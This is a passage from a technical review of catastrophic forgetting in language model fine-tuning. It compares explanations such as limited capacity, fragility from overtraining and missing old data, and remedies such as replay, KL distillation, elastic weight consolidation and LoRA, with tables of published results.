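If limited capacity causes forgetting, too much pretraining should make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this in OLMo-1B, an open model with published versions from different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It did no better than a version with half as much pretraining.

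Springer and colleagues attribute forgetting to sensitivity rather than limited capacity. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had been pretrained longer. Noise contains nothing to learn, so the damage can't come from making room for new information.

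Forgetting could still be related to capacity. A model closer to its capacity may use its weights more precisely, so that any change destroys more of what they store. But if this alone determined how easily a model forgets, two models of the same size with the same pretraining loss should forget about equally.

They don't. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to a pretrained model:

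rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours low curvature. At each step, this method moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the update that would lower the loss from there, and applies that update to the original weights.

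Watts and colleagues compared low-curvature pretraining with standard pretraining in 60-million-parameter models, using 192 billion tokens for each. After fine-tuning on code to the same loss, the pretraining loss rose by 0.5 nats in the standard model but only 0.1 in the low-curvature model. The low-curvature models also forgot less than standard models with equal pretraining loss, so they weren't protected simply by having learned less. In a 1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, using the method for another 50 billion reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

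The learning rate during pretraining also affects forgetting. Developers usually lower it towards the end, which improves the base model but also increases curvature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fragility of overtrained models to this increase. Watts and colleagues found less forgetting when they kept the rate high for longer, although the base model was slightly worse. Even in Marek and colleagues' 6-million-parameter models, a higher pretraining rate reduced forgetting at the same pretraining loss.

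How fine-tuning begins also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining harmed OLMo-1B less when the training objective changed gradually from pretraining to instruction following, or when some pretraining data remained in the training data.

Limited capacity and fragility can both cause forgetting. Marek and colleagues' strong penalty tests how much a model has to forget to learn the new task. Springer's and Watts's experiments measure how much it forgets when nothing in the objective protects the old abilities, which can be far more. Forgetting alone therefore doesn't show that a small model has run out of capacity.

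### Older results on model size

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that larger models forget less, a point on which earlier studies had disagreed. Most of its tests used image classifiers that learned to recognise five kinds of object and then five others. A pretrained model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. In a smaller test, language models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters trained on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the larger models again did better on the two combined.

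However, larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Among image classifiers that started from random weights, larger ones had no clear advantage. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the capacity explanation, because a large untrained network has the most unused capacity.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, on five tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall from the starting score, averaged over the five stages. On exam questions, forgetting rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

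The starting scores explain much of this. The exam questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%. The smallest model began at 27%, so its score had little room to fall. The reading test also has four options, but the models started further above chance on it. The last column of the table shows how much of its advantage over guessing on the reading test each model had lost by the end.

| BLOOMZ size | Exam score, before and after | Exam forgetting (Luo) | Reading score, before and after | Reading forgetting (Luo) | Reading advantage over chance lost |
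|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

On the exam questions, every model's score fell to near chance, so the model with the highest starting score lost the most points. On reading comprehension, the largest model lost the smallest share of its advantage over chance, although by Luo's measure it forgot more than the smallest model.

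The training procedures also differed. Ramasesh and colleagues tried several learning rates on their image classifiers and compared the best combinations of performance on old and new tasks. Luo and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size of BLOOMZ and trained on the tasks in only one order. A rate that suits a 1B model may be too high for a 7B model, and if training erases nearly all the measured knowledge, the model that started with the most will lose the most.

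Later results also suggest that differences in the amount of fine-tuning can look like an effect of model size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that forgetting in Pythia models fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.1 at 12 billion. But the larger models had seen fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter, and they forgot more when training continued. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier work in which longer training eliminated the benefit of size. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started with better general abilities, but SFT on science questions produced the same trade-off between new and old tasks at every size.

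### Evidence from larger models

Springer and colleagues saw no harm from overtraining in a 7B OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The damage in OLMo-1B appeared at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, which the 7B model would reach only after 17 trillion tokens, so the result doesn't show that larger models are immune. It fits both explanations, since more pretraining per parameter could use up more of a model's capacity, make the model more fragile, or both.

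The direct evidence for a capacity limit comes from much smaller models. Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and they inferred how much of a model's capacity was in use from its size and pretraining loss, without measuring the information it stored. When they fine-tuned models of various sizes on mathematics, larger ones forgot less at the same pretraining loss, but even at this scale, replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. Replay also nearly eliminated forgetting in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at least on three benchmarks, so that model apparently had enough capacity for its new task.

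## Missing old data as the cause, and replay as the remedy

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the old tasks out of the loss, so a model can forget them even when it has spare capacity. If this is the main cause of forgetting, the remedy is to mix old data into the new training data, which researchers call replay or rehearsal.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model that has an old behaviour and a new one, and learns how often to produce each. The model can represent any mixture of the two, so limited capacity doesn't cause the forgetting. Training on new examples alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero. If a tenth of the training data is old, the best share of old behaviour is exactly a tenth. However, the toy model has no prompts, so it can produce one behaviour more often only by producing the other less. A language model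 can use the prompt to determine whether to respond in English or Spanish, so it could in principle keep both.

Replay is nearly as old as research on catastrophic forgetting. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces rehearsal to a 1995 proposal by Robins. It dates generative replay, in which a generative model makes up examples of the old tasks, to 2017. A language model can generate these examples itself, so it doesn't need a second model.

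### The replay loss

The penalty in the English–Spanish experiment was one form of replay. In general, the objective is:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × replay loss

The replay loss has two common forms. One is ordinary token prediction on the replayed text:

replay loss = average of −ln p_new( x_t | x_<t )

The other compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning:

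replay loss = average of KL( p_old(· | x_<t) || p_new(· | x_<t) )

This kind of replay uses forward KL with the old model as the teacher, so it is distillation from an earlier version of the same model.

On text sampled from the old model, the two forms have the same gradient on average. Marek and colleagues show this by writing out the divergence over whole texts x:

KL( p_old || p_new ) = E_old[ ln p_old(x) ] − E_old[ ln p_new(x) ]

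Here E_old is an average over texts that the old model generates. The first term doesn't depend on the new model's weights, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The second term is the token-prediction loss.

Individual updates can still differ a lot. Suppose the old model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6 after some prefix, and fine-tuning has just begun, so the new model does too. The gradient for a token's score is the model's probability minus the target. If the target is the old probability, the gradient is zero, which is correct because the model has forgotten nothing. With token prediction, the target is 1 if the sampled text continues with "sofa" and 0 if it doesn't, so the gradient is −0.4 in 60% of samples and +0.6 in the other 40%. These gradients average to zero, but each one moves the weights. Large batches cancel most of this noise, and Marek and colleagues attribute their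 slightly worse results from token prediction to small batches.

### Experiments with self-generated text

In their simplest test, Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely. Freezing a copy of the model before each new task, sampling examples of the earlier tasks from it and mixing them into the training eliminated the forgetting without any stored data. These tasks suit the method unusually well because a model that has learned a rigid format can generate examples that look exactly like its training data.

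In a harder test on ordinary text, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics with λ set to 10. Matching the old probabilities caused the least forgetting, and token prediction caused only slightly more. Replaying the model's own text worked as well as replaying real pretraining data.

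Replay is harder with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct because its pretraining data isn't public. A chat model also normally needs a user's prompt to write anything, and nobody knows which prompts would cover everything the model learned. Marek and colleagues gave it only the marker that opens every document, and it produced text resembling pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while also training it to match its original probabilities on the generated text. This almost eliminated the fall in its benchmark scores.

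Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) had already used the same method with plain token prediction in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics and compared several kinds of added text. The scores are percentages.

| Training | Average on old tasks | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With real pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
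| With the old model's answers to the same questions | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| With text generated from the opening marker | 28.2 | 29.3 |

Training on the old model's answers worked poorly because most of them were wrong, so the model was learning both a good and a bad solution to the same question.

The poor result for real pretraining text is more surprising, since Marek and colleagues found it as good as generated text. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that web text is too noisy. A related reason may be that token prediction matches the KL penalty only on text the model itself generated, as derived above. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the table gives the best result from several amounts of generated text, but Bansal and Sanghavi tried only one amount of real text, equal to the amount of mathematics data. With that same amount of generated text, the scores were 27.4 and 26.0, still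 well above those for real text. They also held the number of updates fixed, so adding any text meant fewer passes through the mathematics data.

In their second experiment, they fine-tuned a distilled student, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medical reasoning. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 45.0% to 35.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 51.7% with generated replay. AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise above the starting score may be luck. Scores on a set of hard science questions fell from 49.0% to 43.4% and recovered only to 44.4% with replay. The average medical score was 52.5% with replay and 48.1% without it. Ordinary fine-tuning halved how often the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was rechecking its work, and replay restored most of this habit. Bansal and Sanghavi think the restored habit is why the medical answers improved.

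### Substitute pretraining data

A developer who lacks the original pretraining data could also use someone else's. Marek and colleagues tried this in the Verilog experiment with the public data behind OLMo 3. Training the model to match its old probabilities on this text worked as well as it did on Llama's own text, but training it on the same text with token prediction caused more forgetting than no replay.

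The "sofa" example shows how this can happen. If "sofa" follows the prefix only 20% of the time in the OLMo data, the average gradient under token prediction is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Training then lowers the probability of "sofa", and the model learns the substitute text as a second new task. With the KL penalty, the target stays at 0.6 whatever the next word is, because the text only supplies prefixes at which to compare the two models. In this experiment, the old model's predictions protected against forgetting, and the text could come from another source.

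Token prediction on substitute data can also reduce forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on German and legal text. Qwen's pretraining data is unavailable, so they replayed data from NVIDIA's Nemotron models. After training on German, the 9B model's scores on old tasks fell by an average of 10.8 points without replay and 3.9 points when the substitute data made up 32% of the training. Replay may have helped here because the Nemotron data was closer to what Qwen had learned from, or because there was more forgetting to undo. Neither study separates these possibilities. The KL version seems safer when it is unclear how well the substitute data matches the original.

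### How much replay is needed

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, concluded that 1% is enough. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text and making up to 5% of the training mixture pretraining data. From 1,500 runs they derived a formula for the damage at the point where each model did best on the new text:

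rise in pretraining loss = A × D^β / ( (1 + B·p) × N )^α + E

D is the number of new tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. The formula predicted the final pretraining loss with an average error of about 0.5%.

In the formula, replay acts like extra parameters. B ranges from 263 for legal opinions to 9,135 for mathematics problems, so replaying 1% has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 3.6 times larger for law and 92 times larger for mathematics. The table shows the rise in pretraining loss, in nats, calculated from the fitted constants for a 41-million-parameter model and 9 million tokens of new text.

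| Share of replay | Mathematics problems | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Replay helps most where the new text is least like the old. The constant E, about 0.05 nats, represents the damage that remains whatever share of the training data is old. Bethune and colleagues attribute this damage to a fine-tuning learning rate higher than the one at the end of pretraining, which would do some harm even if all the data were old.

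Without replay, the formula predicts a rise of 0.14 nats for the 1.27-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics data. By this estimate, a small model with 1% replay forgets slightly less than a model 31 times its size without replay. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models forget mainly because they are small, at least for models pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter, as all five were. In models with little spare capacity, replay can't prevent forgetting without limiting how well the model learns the new task.

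The amount of old text can be tiny. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of old text when it reached its best score on the new text. When Bethune and colleagues restricted the supply further and fine-tuned for a long time, the model trained on the same passages of old text many times and overfitted to them, and its pretraining loss rose.

Larger models and other kinds of training have needed a larger share of replayed data. When Thede and colleagues used 10% replay while training on legal text, pretraining loss still rose by 0.075 nats in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.125 in a 12B Nemotron model. On German, Qwen3.5-9B's loss rose by 0.419 without replay, 0.035 with 17% and 0.019 with 32%. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), which used invented biographies, 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of the old knowledge. One possible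 reason for these differences is the amount of new text. Bethune and colleagues stopped at 30 million tokens, and their formula predicts more forgetting beyond that. The 1% rule is therefore best treated as a finding about small fine-tuning datasets.

A fixed share also wastes some of the replay. Thede and colleagues found that a model forgets some kinds of knowledge far more than others, and that fixed replay lowers forgetting across the board but leaves the worst-hit kinds still the worst hit. Their alternative gives every candidate example a score:

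- **New text:** the model's present loss minus the loss of a specialist model already trained on the new text.
- **Old text:** the model's present loss minus its loss before fine-tuning began.

Each batch takes the highest-scoring examples from both pools. At first the model has forgotten nothing, so every old example scores zero and the batch is nearly all new text. Replay grows as forgetting appears, reaching 19% to 32% of the batch by the end. On legal text, the 9B model's loss rose by 0.031, compared with 0.075 under a fixed 10% replay share, and the model learned the new text equally well. The method needs a specialist model and extra scoring, but a 4B model could choose the data for a 35B one and get results close to those of a fixed 32% share.

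### The effect on the new task

Replay can help a model learn the new task, although developers usually accept it as a hindrance. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from a new domain. The best share of replay lowered the loss on the new domain. Fine-tuning without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much data to reach the same loss for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

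Replay produced similar gains in 8B Llama models, again with substitute data. Replaying general instruction data raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%, and replaying web text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. The benefit disappeared in the small models when most of the new domain's data had already appeared in pretraining.

Kotha and Liang offer two tentative explanations for why replay helps. Loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce this jump or give the model more time to recover from it. Replay may also keep the model from overfitting to a small dataset. In a simple regression problem, fitting only a few noisy new points gave worse predictions than a random guess, and adding old points lowered the error.

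The benefit depends on keeping all the new examples. Kotha and Liang added replay to the full set, whereas one experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with generated replay. This reduced the gain on medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49, and the loss on the worst-affected old task from 1.56 points to 0.68. The differences are small and averaged over only two runs, but their direction is unsurprising.

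### Compute and generation costs

If a developer keeps all the new examples and makes a share ρ of the training replay, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. A 1% share adds about 1% to training time, a 25% share adds a third, and a 50% share doubles it. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more replay always helped models of a given size, but that beyond 25% the compute would be better used on a larger model. That advice is of little use to someone who needs a small model to keep running costs low, because replay adds only to the one-time cost of training.

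Matching probabilities also requires running the old model on the replayed text. Marek and colleagues limited this extra computation by making each replay batch a quarter the size of the new-task batch. Generated replay also requires generating the text, which is slow, but a small amount may be enough. In the OLMo-1B experiment, Bansal and Sanghavi got most of the benefit with only 10% as much generated text as fine-tuning data. The model scored 27.6 on old tasks and 28.4 on mathematics.

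### What generated text may not cover

Earlier methods for language models generated examples of particular tasks instead of sampling freely. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, gave the base model pairs of real examples from an old task and had it write similar ones. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answers, and they used clustering to choose a varied subset. They trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks in sequence and measured how far its score on each of the first four had fallen by the end. The score measures overlap with a reference answer on a 100-point scale.

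| Replay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| None | −42.4 |
| 1% of the real examples | −4.0 |
| 10% of the real examples | −3.0 |
| Generated examples | −0.8 |

The method still needs some real examples (1% of them here) or handwritten ones, and someone has to know which tasks to protect.

A developer can't list everything a model is able to do, so replay also has to protect tasks that aren't on the list. Cho and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B to classify the stance of Chinese texts and measuring its accuracy on four old tasks kept out of the replay data. Without replay, average accuracy on those tasks fell by 4.34 points. Replaying one other task barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 3.99 points. With generated replay of four other tasks, it rose by 1.07 points, with almost no effect on the new task.

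Variety in the replayed data therefore matters a great deal, though the test was fairly easy because the four tasks that Cho and colleagues held back were similar to the replayed ones. Both sets included exam questions and arithmetic word problems. The experiment doesn't show whether varied replay would protect less similar behavior, such as refusing harmful requests.

Smaller models forgot somewhat more. After training on medical questions with the same four kinds of generated replay, the 4B model kept 96.0% of its earlier correct answers on the held-out tasks, the 1.7B model 93.3% and the 0.6B model 88.7%. Only the 4B model, when told what the new task was, could choose a better pair than chance when there was room to replay just two of the four tasks. Since each model generated its own replay, the smallest may have forgotten more because it learned less reliably, because its replay text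 was worse, or both.

Sampling from the opening marker avoids the need for a list, but a limited sample is likely to miss rare material, just as rare outcomes are the first to disappear in model collapse. Bansal and Sanghavi also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. This is a common way to keep generated text coherent, but it makes rare material even rarer. Because the sampled text resembles pretraining data, it may also contain few conversations. Marek and colleagues tested their chat model on science and general knowledge, so their results don't show whether it still followed instructions or refused harmful requests as before.

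Generated text is also limited by what the old model can produce. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* points out that generated replay requires more of the model than stored data does, because the model must be able to write out the knowledge it is meant to keep. A small student may recognise a correct answer but seldom write it.

A newer variant of replay requires stored prompts but no stored answers. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the model in training answers prompts from earlier domains, and its frozen predecessor supplies the target probabilities on those answers. The method therefore compares the two models on text that the new one writes. Shen and colleagues apply replay to RL by storing a model's earlier successful answers.

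## Movement of important weights as the cause, and constraints on weights as the remedy

Old tasks depend on some of a model's weights far more than on others. If models forget because fine-tuning moves the important ones, a developer can prevent forgetting by holding those weights near their old values and letting the rest move freely. Unlike replay, this method adds no old text to the training batches.

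### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues proposed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They justified it with Bayes' rule, but the same formula follows from the KL replay penalty, KL(p_old || p_new), when the weights change only slightly.

Suppose fine-tuning changes each weight θ_i by δ_i. For small changes, the new model's log-probability of a text x is approximately:

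ln p_new(x) ≈ ln p_old(x) + Σ_i g_i(x)·δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij(x)·δ_i·δ_j

Here g_i is the slope of the log-probability with respect to weight i, and H_ij is its second derivative with respect to weights i and j, both at the old weights. Averaging ln p_old − ln p_new over the old model's texts gives the divergence:

KL ≈ −Σ_i E_old[ g_i ]·δ_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j E_old[ H_ij ]·δ_i·δ_j

The first term is zero. The slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p, and weighting by p cancels the division:

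E_old[ g_i ] = Σ_x p_old(x) · [ ∂p_old(x)/∂θ_i ] / p_old(x) = ∂/∂θ_i Σ_x p_old(x) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing a weight can't change their sum. Differentiating once more shows that −E_old[ H_ij ] equals E_old[ g_i·g_j ], the Fisher information F_ij. (*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) reaches the same result by differentiating the divergence twice.) This leaves:

KL ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij·δ_i·δ_j

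A model with a billion weights has a billion billion values of F_ij, so EWC keeps only those where i = j. With F_i = E_old[ g_i² ], the training objective becomes:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × ½ Σ_i F_i·δ_i²

F_i measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to weight i. Moving a weight with sensitivity 10 by 0.1 changes the outputs by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 nats. A weight with sensitivity 0.1 has to move by 1, ten times as far, to change them by the same amount.

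Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. When they pulled every weight equally strongly toward its old value, the network kept much of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC it remembered the first task and learned the second. They also trained a network on ten Atari games, switching between them. EWC let it learn several games instead of at most one, but it scored lower overall than ten separate networks.

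"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" argues that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) should work because large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so one that suits the new task probably lies near the old weights. As with the replay penalty, a small student that has used up its capacity is less likely to have such a setting nearby.

### Why the approximation fails for large changes

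EWC keeps only the terms where i = j, so it ignores how weights interact. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with sensitivity 10. Raising both by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2 nats, but EWC estimates 0.1. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, but EWC's estimate is still 0.1.

The second problem is that EWC measures sensitivity only at the old weights. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and the right one's score is 6 higher, which gives it a probability of 0.9975. The sensitivity to that lead is only 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025, because a small change hardly affects such a confident prediction. EWC therefore estimates that removing the lead would produce a KL divergence of 0.044 nats from the original predictions. The true divergence is 0.68 nats, 15 times as much, because the two tokens would become equally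 likely.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of this in their Atari networks. They added noise only in directions that, according to the Fisher information, had no effect on the output, and the scores fell anyway. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

### When forgetting can be bounded

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how much one can learn about a whole training run from such local measurements. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked up to 64 facts in each. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely alternative, fell below zero.

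They first changed the weights slightly and measured how each margin responded. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at their standard learning rate. But five predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model.

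They then tried to calculate an upper limit on the chance of forgetting each fact:

bound = exp( −(a − R)² / ( 2·[ V + c·(a − R)/3 ] ) )

Here, a is how far the margin stays above a boundary near zero in a reference run, V is the estimated variance of the margin, and c is the largest effect one update can have. R measures how much the margin's response to a nudge changes during the run. With invented values of a = 0.6, V = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the bound is 0.01% if R is 0 and 0.8% if R is 0.2. If R is as large as a, the formula gives no guarantee.

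The formula was unreliable without R. When Su and Zhang set R to zero, the formula put the chance of forgetting below 5% for 81% of the facts, but it failed in 14 of 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. Every fact it failed on had an R at least as large as a. With the measured R, the formula covered only 24% of the facts but held in all 112 combinations, and the models never forgot a covered fact in 34,256 checks. Most facts with a large R also survived, so a large R means only that the method can't show that forgetting is unlikely.

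Su and Zhang could therefore bound forgetting for facts whose response to weight changes stayed fairly stable during training. Their runs lasted only 40 or 80 updates and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, responses stopped being proportional to the size of the nudge after about ten updates. EWC relies on a similar local approximation over runs that can last thousands of updates, so only experiments can show whether it works.

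### EWC in language models

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter chat model on Lithuanian web text. Its scores on English tests fell when it was trained without elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Adding EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English tests and improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. They tried penalty strengths from 100 to a trillion, and the model hardly changed at the top of that range. They didn't compare EWC with simpler methods.

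*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reported less favourable results for EWC, which reduced forgetting but severely impaired learning. Choosing the training text carefully reduced forgetting more and impaired learning less.

The result may depend on the text used to estimate sensitivity. Šliogeris and colleagues used exam questions from MMLU, which provide little information about a model's other abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applied a similar penalty to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, and reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points. Estimating sensitivity from a broader set of texts reduced forgetting further. The definition of F_i averages over the old model's own texts, so that model could in principle generate the texts needed to estimate F_i, as in generated replay.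 Many researchers instead use the answers in a dataset. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that the two versions agree if the data follow the same distribution as the model's predictions.

EWC also has to store an old value and a sensitivity for every weight. Adam already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that this average worked slightly better than the Fisher information in three kinds of EWC test. A later section covers a July 2026 method that also uses Fisher information to reduce forgetting in RL.

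### Pulling back every weight, and lower learning rates

The simplest constraint pulls every weight towards its original value with the same strength, which is EWC with every F_i set to 1. *A Deafening Silence* compares this with other simple constraints in Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. The percentages are relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Constraint | Reduction in forgetting | Reduction in learning |
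|---|---|---|
| Weak pull (λ = 10) | 11% | 1% |
| Medium pull (λ = 30) | 29% | 4% |
| Strong pull (λ = 100) | 64% | 15% |
| A tenth of the learning rate | 99% | 54% |
| Lowest six layers frozen | −3% | 11% |

Pulling weights towards their original values during fine-tuning reduces forgetting, but a stronger pull also reduces learning. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls weights towards zero. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on code in which models with weight decay forgot about as much as models without it.

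The lower learning rate nearly eliminated forgetting but also halved the learning, because the model took smaller steps over the same amount of text. For a fairer comparison, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different rates until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates still caused less forgetting, with or without replay.

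Training at a tenth of the learning rate took about ten times as many updates. Each further reduction also helped less. Once the steps are small enough, training follows almost the same path through the weights whatever the step size, so smaller steps take longer without removing the forgetting that occurs along that path. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and reach the target much sooner without the extra forgetting.

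### LoRA

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W_new = W_old + (α/r)·B·A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their effect. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million (0.8%). LoRA restricts the form of the change to the weights but doesn't directly limit the size of that change or protect the weights that old tasks depend on.

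Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, in Llama-2-7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of HumanEval problems and averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and science used to measure forgetting. The best LoRA model solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%. When trained on mathematical web text, LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning and forgot almost as much. Its best score on word problems was 20.3%, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning. LoRA generally had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, while full fine-tuning had the better one for mathematics.

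LoRA also preserved more variety than full fine-tuning. Out of 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the LoRA model produced more distinct solutions than the fully fine-tuned model, though fewer than the original model. This is a crude measure because two solutions that differ only in formatting count as distinct.

Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot *more* in the 205-million-parameter model from their replay experiment. Several differences could explain this:

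- **Subject:** they trained on mathematics, where LoRA also had the worse trade-off in Biderman's tests.
- **Learning rate:** Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method, and LoRA's was about ten times higher. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate, 10⁻⁵, for both.
- **Length of training:** Marek and colleagues stopped each run when its loss on held-out mathematics began to rise, so the slower method may have trained for many more updates.
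- **Model and measure:** their model was much smaller, and they measured loss on pretraining text instead of accuracy on benchmarks.

The low rate probably explains why LoRA learned less. It doesn't explain the extra forgetting by itself, since lower rates usually reduce forgetting.

LoRA trains very few parameters but can still make a disruptive change to a model. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy on the new task, but that even in a single model, some choices of α and learning rate made it forget more. The paper traced the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", directions in the new weight matrix that have a large effect but resemble none of the old matrix's directions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them. Shrinking them after training greatly reduced forgetting and barely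 affected the new task.

How a LoRA model compares with another model also depends on the other model's learning rate. In these results from *A Deafening Silence*, again for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Korean, forgetting is the rise in loss on old text and learning is the fall in loss on Korean, both in nats.

| Training | Learning rate | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10⁻⁴ | 0.63 | 0.38 |
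| Full fine-tuning | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| LoRA | 10⁻³ | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| LoRA, with the output layer also trained | 10⁻³ | 2.82 | 0.19 |

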